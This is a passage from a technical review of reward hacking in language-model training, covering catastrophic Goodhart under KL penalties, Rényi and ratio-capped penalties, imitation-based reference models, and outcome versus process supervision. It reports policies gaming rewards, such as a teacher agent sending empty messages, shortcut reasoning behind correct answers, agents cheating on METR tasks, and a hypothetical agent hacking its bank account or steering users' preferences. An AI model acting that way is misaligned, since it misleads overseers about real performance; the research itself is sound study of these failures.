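The true reward may gain nothing from this. If $V$ is light-tailed, a policy with a small enough KL divergence can't raise its average by much. This follows from the inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' divergence limit. For some positive $\lambda$, the average of $e^{\lambda(V-\mu)}$ under the reference model is finite, where $\mu$ is the mean of $V$, and a policy at divergence $K$ gains at most

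$$\frac{K + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(V-\mu)}\big]}{\lambda}.$$

As $K$ shrinks, a smaller $\lambda$ brings this bound down to zero. A heavy-tailed error can thus send the average proxy reward to infinity while the true reward stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this failure to improve the true reward catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem doesn't imply that the policy becomes worse than the reference model. That could happen if the true reward had a heavy tail of losses, because a small KL divergence would then not limit the average loss.

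The result also applies to a KL penalty on occupancy measures, so comparing the states an agent visits doesn't remove the problem if the comparison still uses KL divergence.

### Light tails, independence and what happens without it

Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result. If $V$ and $X$ are light-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weight $\beta$ goes to zero. The exponential tilt shows why. Its factor for each response splits in two:

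$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}.$$

When $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of $V$, so the true reward is the same as it would be with a perfect reward and the same $\beta$. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy raises the average of $V$ by 1 and the average of $X$ by 4, at a KL divergence of 2.5 nats. The error accounts for 2 of those nats, so the noise makes training inefficient but not harmful.

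(The theorem needs slightly more than the paper's definition of light tails. With an exponential tail, $Z$ becomes infinite once $\beta$ is small enough, and then no best policy exists. Normal tails avoid this.)

The tails of the error matter in the same way when selection replaces the KL penalty. Suppose a trainer keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and raises that threshold indefinitely. If the error is independent of the true reward $V$ and has sufficiently heavy tails, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to its starting value. An extreme proxy reward then almost always comes from an extreme error, so passing the threshold gives no information about quality. If the tails of the error instead fall faster than any exponential, the average true reward grows without limit.

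Assuming that the error is independent of the true reward $V$ is a strong assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it. It isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of $V$. In their example, $V$ is normally distributed and the proxy is exact except when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with a larger variance than $V$. Almost every response with a very high proxy reward then comes from this middle range, so the true reward levels off.

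Even a bounded error in the reward can do great damage if it depends on the response. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a model with good outputs, which have a true reward of 0, and bad ones, which have a true reward of −1. An AI judge scores the good outputs correctly but overrates the bad ones. Suppose it gives bad outputs a reward of 1, and they make up one in 1,000 of the reference model's responses. On the reference model's own text, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. But with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of a bad output by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so 96% of responses are bad under the policy that maximises the judge's reward minus the KL penalty. That policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 6.4 nats, not much more than that of best-of-1,000 sampling.

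Dandapanthula and colleagues report the same problem in experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy. Reward hacking persisted after they corrected the judge with expert labels on the reference model's typical outputs, because those outputs rarely included the ones the judge overrated.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat.

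The OpenAssistant model's scores for random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama's text. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with somewhat more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. The researchers give more weight to the Llama result, because a trained language model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

Sampling seldom produces text with extreme scores, so another experiment used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 rounds, the best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. Picking the best of 1.7 million responses would produce the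 same divergence and gain far more reward.

These tests are consistent with light tails, but they aren't conclusive even for these two models. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and a light-tailed proxy reward doesn't strictly guarantee a light-tailed error, though Kwa and colleagues think exceptions are unlikely.

If the error has light tails, heavy-tailed error can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true reward depend on each other, because text that exploits a reward model may also have features that people dislike. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' preference for extremal Goodhart. But Kwa and colleagues don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

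Rewards outside chat may behave differently. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the researchers' earlier blog post, cites financial returns, which are heavy-tailed, and agents that exploit flaws in physics simulators to reach values thousands of times higher than normal. An agent rewarded for its wealth could get most of its expected reward from a tiny chance of hacking its own bank account.

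### Whether training would find such a policy

The policy in the proof behaves like the reference model almost all the time. In the second row of the table, only one response in a million has a reward above the threshold. Anyone who read a few thousand responses would probably see nothing unusual. The blog post originally concluded that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference model by watching its actions.

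A reader objected that, for the policy to learn this behaviour, training would have to sample some of the extreme responses. Rewards large enough to change the policy despite being so rare should be easy to spot as outliers. The exception would be a policy that had worked out the reward function and produced such responses without ever being rewarded for one, which the reader considered much more speculative. The post's author called the criticism fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

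The example's numbers support the objection. In ten million responses, the reference model would produce about ten with a reward above 1,000. Those ten would stand out in a log of the rewards, since half of all responses have a reward below 1.5. A reward above a million comes up once in a trillion responses, so a run of ten million would have one chance in 100,000 of containing one. Training that learns only from sampled responses would almost certainly have no such response to reinforce.

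The author still worries about future training methods that generalise better to situations absent from the policy's training, or that hide the rewards from human view. He says he has no particular sense that the field is heading that way.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find these policies, which Kwa and colleagues say are only one family among many with high penalised scores. They think training would more likely raise both reward and divergence, which could improve the true reward too. They are more pessimistic when trainers cap the divergence or adjust $\beta$ to hold it at a target. A policy at the cap could still increase its average proxy reward by making its rare hacks more extreme, in exchange for worse ordinary responses. They present this as a plausible but unproven argument about a simplified model.

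### Bounded rewards and capped ratios

Kwa and colleagues' simplest remedy is to bound the reward. If every reward is between 0 and 1, a policy at KL divergence $K$ from the reference policy can raise the average reward by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. At 0.006 nats, that is about 0.05, whatever the shape of the reward distribution.

The theorem doesn't cover answer verifiers and end-state checks that give 0 or 1, because their rewards are bounded. The bound prevents unlimited reward at vanishing KL divergence, but ordinary reward hacking is still possible, as in Dandapanthula and colleagues' example, where rewards stay between −1 and 1.

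Trainers have to bound the reward for each response, not just the average reward. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that bounds only the average, for instance by passing it through a logistic function. When rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can bring the bounded average close to its maximum while barely diverging from the reference model. Every near-optimal policy therefore stays close to the reference model and gains almost no true reward.

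*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the reward model's unbounded score with the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater would prefer the response to a reference response. This probability lies between 0 and 1, and the paper attributes its stable training to this bound.

But bounding the reward can also create a mismatch with what the trainers want. A share-trading agent that gets the same reward for every profit above some limit has no incentive to pursue an enormous gain over a large one. If every loss beyond some limit also gets the same reward, the agent has no incentive to keep a bad loss from becoming ruinous.

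The other remedy is to cap the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The policies in the table multiply the probability of extreme responses by 1,000 and by a million. Under a cap of ten, the policy could at best choose among the top tenth of responses, which in the same example would raise the average reward from 2 to about 6.3. The cap also limits harm, because no outcome can become more than ten times as common as it was under the reference model. Jessica Taylor proposed a method of this kind, the quantiliser, in 2016. It guarantees a limit on the loss of true reward even if an adversary chooses the errors, provided the reference model is safe. For a language model, this guarantee requires a cap on whole responses rather than on each token, since doubling the probability of each of 20 tokens makes the sequence about a million times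 more likely.

### Experiments with heavier tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested a softer version of this idea. They replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big)^{\alpha}\Big], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

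The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and at $\alpha = 2$ it equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$. Higher orders penalise large increases in probability more heavily. In the earlier example, raising the tail probability from $1/t^2$ to $1/t$ gives an order-2 divergence of about 0.69 nats however high the threshold $t$ is, whereas the KL divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows.

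Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in proxy reward when tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$. This condition covers many heavy-tailed distributions but excludes power laws such as $1/t^2$. The result bounds only the gain in proxy reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

In one set of experiments, researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model, with a stronger reward model as the gold standard. Common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, as Kwa and colleagues had found, so the researchers made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses. With these transformed rewards, the gold score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty,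 but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of responses, so with the same reward model it would have picked the same responses before and after the transformation. The collapse therefore came from the scale of the scores and how training responded to it. But the comparison favours the Rényi penalties, because all runs used the same penalty weight and Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence for a given pair of policies. The Rényi runs therefore had a stronger penalty as well as a different one. It is also unclear how directly the experiment tests the theorem, because standard GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which limits the influence of even the most extreme reward.

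Zhang and colleagues also ran an attack in which the heavy tails came from the reward model itself. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model received the policy's token IDs directly, without conversion to text, and did not see the prompt. Some nonsensical sequences got abnormally high scores. With a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while a separate reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and levelled off. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary text and still give extreme scores to sequences found during training, though the unusual input format makes this weak evidence about normal training.

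KL penalties can still help with ordinary reward models. In one experiment in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained with PPO and a KL penalty had a win rate of 40.2% at a divergence of 9.2. Without the penalty, the win rate was 7.2% and the divergence was 192.6. Other restraints may work better, including with bounded rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that penalising large gradients outperformed a KL penalty in several tasks. In mathematics with rule-based rewards, the gradient penalty kept the policy from concentrating on the format of its answers.

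### When the reference model only imitates people

All of these penalties assume that staying close to the reference model is safe. Cohen and colleagues question this assumption. Developers would like to keep the policy close to a trusted policy, such as the behaviour of careful people, but they only have a model trained to predict what those people write or do.

A policy can have a low KL divergence from a model trained to imitate people and still have a high divergence from the people themselves. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. Training penalises the imitator for giving low probability to what people did, so this mistake adds only 0.01 nats to its loss. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do.

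A careful imitator can't avoid such mistakes in new situations. One hypothesis about a person is that she will go on behaving as she always has. Another is that she will do so until some unprecedented event, and then say nothing for the rest of her life. Both fit the past data equally well. An imitator that weighs hypotheses by Bayes' rule must give some probability to the second, and if it favours simple explanations, it can't give a simple change of behaviour a very low probability.

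Cohen and colleagues make this exact with Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. The imitator, $\xi$, considers every computer program that could predict the data and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$. The complexity $K(\cdot)$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces or recognises it. Let $E$ be an event that happens now for the first time, $U_m$ the reward function over a lifetime of $m$ steps, $h$ the history so far, and $v$ any value below the best achievable reward. Then some policy $\pi$ earns more than $v$ and satisfies

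$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) < \big[d + K(U_m) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h))\big]\ln 2 \ \text{ nats}.$$

The constant $d$ covers the code for a search procedure and a few conditions, and Cohen and colleagues describe it as small. (The theorem in the paper divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound, but the proof supports the version here.)

For any program that predicts people, the proof builds a variant that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens. After that, the variant searches for a policy that earns more than $v$ and predicts that policy's actions. The extra code takes $\Delta$ bits, the sum in the square brackets, so the variant's starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. The two have made identical predictions so far, so the data haven't changed this ratio. Adding up all such variants shows that the imitator gives every sequence of the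 new policy's actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the policy gives it. The log ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is therefore at most $\Delta \ln 2$.

The term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ appears because the search needs a target that a program can compute. Rounding $v\,\xi(h)$ down to a power of two gives a target that takes few bits to specify and still guarantees at least half of the best achievable reward, while a higher target may take more bits.

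The bound applies to the total KL divergence over all the policy's remaining actions, so the average per action shrinks as the number of actions grows. If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, the total would be 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. The policy can also imitate the reference model, which adds no KL divergence, until something simple and unprecedented happens, and then use the entire 69 nats at that point.

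More training data helps surprisingly little. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, and affects it only because simple events occur as data accumulates, so the events that haven't yet happened are more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The event can be as simple as reaching a certain time step, and there are always large time-step numbers with short descriptions.

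The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists close to the imitator, but not that the policy is harmful. For that, Cohen and colleagues rely on separate arguments that near-maximal reward from an imperfect reward function tends to be bad. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, and nobody knows the size of the terms in the bound for a real language model.

The paper shows that the problem isn't specific to KL divergence, since total variation distance, another common measure, does worse. Under a limit on that distance, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximise the reward, even if the reference model is perfect. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action that the reference model would never take.

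### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without chat training, played the student and also served as the reference model. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

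The researchers first tried the usual per-token KL penalty but couldn't find a good weight. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became insignificant, or the agent never learned anything. They then designed a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

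The agents, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply with an empty message, which the rating model scored as neutral, 0.5. The agents used much of their KL budget on the first few empty messages. Mixtral then continued the pattern, so further empty messages added very little KL divergence. Agents with a budget of 20 nats also used some of it to switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more exchanges, and therefore more rewards, into the conversation. Agents with 10 nats didn't have enough budget for this and sent empty messages less reliably.

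GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the less optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model v. 10-nat agents | reference, 84.7% | reference, 71.0% |
| Reference model v. 20-nat agents | reference, 88.7% | reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat v. 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation to 512 tokens without changing the budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because the longer conversation had more tokens left after the switch to empty messages. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

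Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agents moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. If a policy always behaves in some way and its divergence from the reference model is 10 nats, the reference model must behave that way with probability at least $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Although they did not examine the training data, they doubt that even one in 22,000 of its conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence.

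The experiment supports the claim that a policy can incur a KL penalty once to push an imitative model into a simple pattern, then stay there with almost no further penalty. Heavy tails can't explain the result, because the reward was bounded. But the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. In the theorem, the policy is simple because a short program can search for high reward, whereas in the experiment silence was simple and happened to be well rewarded. The agent also received a reward after every reply instead of one at the end, and training adjusted only a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations.

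### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its hypotheses, so one hypothesis is enough to give an action some probability. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

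$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\alpha_h} \nu(a \mid h).$$

The set $\mathcal{M}^\alpha_h$ contains each hypothesis whose weight, given the history $h$, is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ admits more hypotheses and makes the imitator more cautious.

Suppose two hypotheses remain. One gives three actions the probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the other gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lower of its two probabilities, which are 0.7, 0.1 and 0. These add up to 0.8, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 the imitator asks a person what to do.

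If the set includes the true description of the trusted people, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the people, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the people. If the people would never take some action, a policy with finite divergence from the imitator can't take it either. With a small enough $\alpha$, the set includes the true description at every step with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes.

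The drawback is that the agent sometimes stops and needs a person to answer. The earlier work proves that the sum of the cubes of the agent's probabilities of asking is finite over an infinite lifetime, so requests eventually become rare. The method may also prevent the agent from doing much better than the people it imitates.

A larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build the pessimistic imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. If every model gave some probability to the same simple behaviour that people would never choose, taking the lowest of their predictions wouldn't rule that behaviour out.

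## Unsound steps that a final-answer check cannot see

A KL penalty limits how far training can move a policy, but neither it nor an answer verifier distinguishes sound reasoning from unsound. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer or end state, while process supervision gives feedback on the steps. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that reason about audio recordings, points out that outcome supervision gives a lucky guess the same reward as careful analysis. The effect on a policy's reasoning depends on how often unsound steps lead to right answers.

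### A shortcut behind 30% of correct answers

Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts at training problems and gets 60 right. Sound working produced 42 of the right answers. The other 18 came from a shortcut, such as multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third, which works on many of these problems but fails on new ones. Every correct response gets the same multiplier, so 18 of the 60 positive updates, or 30%, reinforce the shortcut.

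The shortcut's share can differ if we count tokens instead of responses. The original form of GRPO averages over the tokens within each response, so the shortcut's share stays at 30% regardless of response length. A common variant averages over all the tokens in a batch. Under that variant, shortcut responses half as long as sound ones would supply about 18% of the positive token updates.

Neither figure determines whether the shortcut will spread, because that also depends on how often it fails. With a baseline of 0.6, the average success rate, the same 60 correct answers could come from either of these policies:

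| Shortcut on training problems | Sound attempts (correct) | Shortcut attempts (correct) | Average reward minus baseline, sound | Average reward minus baseline, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often fails | 60 (42) | 40 (18) | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Usually works | 80 (42) | 20 (18) | −0.075 | +0.30 |

In the first row, training discourages the shortcut overall, even though 30% of the positive updates support it. In the second row, training favours the shortcut over sound working. If every attempt used the shortcut, accuracy on the training problems would rise from 60% to 90%. Accuracy on new problems would fall from 42% to zero, assuming sound attempts succeed as often there as on the training problems.

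More generally, let $q$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning, $a$ the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, and $b$ the chance after unsound reasoning. The baseline is $qa + (1-q)b$, so the average reward minus the baseline is

$$(1-q)(a-b) \ \text{ for sound reasoning}, \qquad -q(a-b) \ \text{ for unsound reasoning}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) studies this set-up, in which the reasoning and the answer are labelled separately and only the answer is rewarded. The claim in its title holds in these formulas whenever $a$ is greater than $b$. The incentive is weak when the two are close, as they may be on true-or-false questions, where a random guess is right half the time. Every response with a correct answer also gets the same reward, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

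### The 2022 comparison of outcome and process supervision

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared outcome supervision with process supervision on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. For outcome supervision, they showed the model five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions to each problem, and fine-tuned the model on those with the right final answer. They repeated this for several rounds. For process supervision, they fine-tuned the model on solutions written by people.

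Human annotators then checked 200 correctly answered problems per model for faulty steps. In the table, each model's final answer is the most common one among 96 samples.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then outcome | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The two approaches gave similar final answers, but the outcome-trained model made more mistakes in its intermediate steps. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated six a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day". It then multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

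The annotations were noisy. The outcome-only figure ranges from 7.9% if both annotators had to report a mistake to 31.7% if only one did, and the figure for human-written solutions ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%. The study shows that imitating human solutions led to sounder steps than outcome training did, but it gives no reasoning-error rate for the prompted model before outcome training, so it does not show that outcome training made the steps worse. The only before-and-after comparison is between the last two rows, where the rise from 11.4% to 12.1% was not statistically significant.

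Uesato and colleagues got better results from outcome labels by first using them to train a reward model, which predicted after each step whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Training the policy against this reward model, instead of directly on final answers, cut the rate of faulty steps from 12.4% to 5.5% when the reward model also picked the final response in both cases. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer. They caution that this may not carry over to other fields, because wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers.

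### Grading the reasoning behind correct answers

Chess allows a stricter test because a program can check intermediate claims. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught language models to analyse a position in a fixed format. The model gives a likely continuation and an estimated chance of winning for each candidate move, then chooses a move. The researchers taught the format with 10,000 synthetic examples built from a chess engine's analysis, then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding the correct move and a valid format but not the analysis. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

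| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct move | 21.2% | 53.4% |
| Average error in the stated chance of winning (0 to 1) | 0.310 | 0.452 |
| Continuation moves that match the engine's | 32.3% | 18.3% |
| Chosen move is the candidate with the highest stated chance of winning | 96.1% | 72.1% |

After training, the policy chose far better moves but described the positions less accurately. In 28% of positions, it chose a move other than the one its own analysis rated highest, up from 4% before training. When Kim and colleagues also rewarded the checkable claims, the policy found the correct move just as often (53.6%), and its claims became more accurate than before training. Better play therefore did not require the loss of accuracy seen under outcome supervision. The researchers report the same pattern in arithmetic on GSM8K.

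Results on logic problems were more mixed. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on true-or-false questions and had a larger language model judge the reasoning. On the hard test questions, the share of correct answers rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the share that were both correct and soundly reasoned rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%.

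Dividing the second pair of figures by the first shows that about 20% of correct answers had sound reasoning before training and 24% afterwards, a slight improvement. But the share of all questions answered correctly with unsound reasoning rose from 37% to 69%, so someone who took a correct answer as a sign of sound reasoning would have been misled almost twice as often.

Guessing helps on true-or-false questions, but it can't explain every correct answer that comes with unsound reasoning. Chen, Zhou and Zhang also used puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. A puzzle with eight people has 256 possible answers, yet the outcome-trained policy answered 94.3% of the puzzles correctly and reasoned soundly on only 47.9%. Unless the judge was too strict, many of the unsound responses must have contained a good deal of useful reasoning alongside an error or a gap.

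Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *FAPO* that many models used to detect faulty reasoning are too strict, flagging trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions. For their own measurements they used Qwen3-32B, one of the stronger judges, which found faulty reasoning in 20% to 40% of the correct responses from three models they had not yet trained. During reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got more and more answers right, but the share of correct responses with faulty reasoning stayed at about 30%.

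For a single problem, the exponential tilt predicts that the share of correct responses with unsound steps stays constant, so the number of these responses rises with accuracy. If that share were 30% and accuracy doubled from 30% to 60%, correct responses with unsound steps would rise from 9% to 18% of all responses.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether rewarding these responses was harmful. When they treated responses with correct answers but faulty reasoning as wrong, the policy improved more slowly at first but ended with higher scores on AIME 2024. They conclude that faulty solutions help a policy learn while it can't yet produce sound ones, but hinder it once it can.

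In an October 2026 study, *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Son, Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7,000 mathematics problems and compared it with three models trained by other methods. They took 100 problems that all four models had answered correctly and graded the reasoning by hand, without knowing which model had written it. They counted a response as spurious if it left an error uncorrected or gave too little support for its answer, but not if it made a mistake and then explicitly repaired it.

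Under ordinary GRPO, 32% of the correct responses were spurious. With 100 responses, sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. The rate was 37% for a method that favours unusual responses and 18% for the researchers' own method, which favours responses that resemble the others in their group. The audit did not include the model before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether GRPO raised or lowered the rate. It does show that a substantial share of correct answers can come from unsound reasoning, and this finding doesn't depend on an AI judge's opinion.

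Only Kim and colleagues found a clear decline in the soundness of reasoning caused by outcome training, in both chess and school arithmetic. In the other studies, correct answers became more common while the reasoning behind them stayed about as sound, or there was no earlier measurement for comparison.

### Growing confidence in wrong answers

A right-or-wrong reward also does not depend on the probabilities the policy assigned to its tokens. A wrong response gets zero whether its decisive token had a probability of 0.3 or 0.99.

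In *Momentum for Reasoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of confidence at what they call critical tokens. A token counted as critical if it was among the 10% in a response where the policy was least certain what to write next, and if training had changed its log-probability by at least 0.3. Critical tokens made up between 4% and 9% of the text over the course of training. Their average entropy, which is lower when the policy is more confident, started at about 1.6 in both right and wrong responses but fell faster in the wrong ones. By the end, the policy was more confident at critical tokens in wrong responses than in right ones.

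GRPO can't correct such mistakes when every response to a problem is wrong. In one of the GRPO runs, about a quarter of the batches gave no gradient because all the rewards were equal. Training on other problems could also make the policy more confident in a method that fails on this one.

Selection could also produce the pattern. As accuracy improves, training corrects many of the low-confidence mistakes, so a growing share of the remaining wrong responses comes from problems where the policy assigns high probability to a wrong method. The average confidence of wrong responses would then rise even if the policy had not become more confident in any particular mistake. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations, and the set of critical tokens also changes during training.

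Some evidence suggests that the confidence does harm. Chen, Shen and colleagues designed a reward that includes a penalty for very low entropy at critical tokens in wrong responses. Removing that penalty lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 55.4% to 51.7%. All their experiments used Qwen2.5 models and mathematics problems.

### Whether training makes reasoning harder to read

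Readability is separate from soundness, because a wrong step can be clear and a valid argument can leave out too much for anyone to follow. Uesato and colleagues noted that training on final answers alone gives a model no reason to write steps that a person can understand, and the sentence about going out face masks is an example.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 reasoning tasks in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using another language model as the reader. They removed the final answer from a piece of reasoning and asked the reader to work out the answer, once with the original question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

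Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks after outcome-only training of Qwen2.5-3B. On matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy could improve while the written reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. But sufficiency rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and intersections that a reader could check. Across all tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (rank correlation 0.57). Reasoning that was clear before training tended to stay clear.

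Part of the explanation may be that the model didn't always need the reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much this changed the probability of its original answer. By the end of training, the cuts made little difference on 18 of the 40 tasks. On tasks where the reasoning was neither sufficient nor important to the answer, models they trained to answer directly did as well or slightly better.

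Under the policy gradient, if the policy reaches the same answer whatever it writes first, the intermediate tokens have zero advantage and the reward does nothing to keep them readable. If the answer depends on written calculations, the reward favours getting them right, which often means writing them out.

The sufficiency test only indirectly measures how readable the reasoning is for people. A person would normally have the question, so reasoning that relies on the question could fail the test and still be clear to them. Reasoning that skips steps could also pass if the reader model can fill them in.

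### Agents that reach the right end state the wrong way

Unsound steps rarely help in mathematics, but they can help an agent. Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that is rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction and could steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In the formulas above, $b$ would then be greater than $a$, and training would favour this undesirable behaviour on average. If people instead scored each action on its merits when the assistant took it, later changes in their preferences wouldn't raise the score.

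How much such behaviour raises an agent's score can depend on how evaluators count it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. This evaluation doesn't show what caused the cheating or whether training on end-state checks contributed.

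### The case for rewarding outcomes

Outcome supervision remains attractive despite these problems, partly because it requires little labelling. In the 2022 experiment, labelling a final answer took one to four tokens per question, whereas a written solution took hundreds. The two methods reached nearly the same accuracy, so the extra labels added little where only the answer matters.

Outcome rewards are also hard to win through persuasion. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe verifiers as a source of objective reward signals when a program can check correctness. A fake platform rule that wins full marks from an AI judge wouldn't help a policy whose final answer has to equal 26. Judges of reasoning can also be wrong about which steps are faulty, as the complaints about unsimplified fractions show.

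A reward for results leaves a system free to use methods that people wouldn't. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where a system can improve a layout using measurements such as power consumption and area. Supervising each design decision would require detailed expert knowledge of chip layout, and might rule out good designs that experts wouldn't have considered. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback otherwise. In education, for instance, a final answer isn't a complete measure, because a student also needs correct steps.

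## How changes in intermediate tokens are detected

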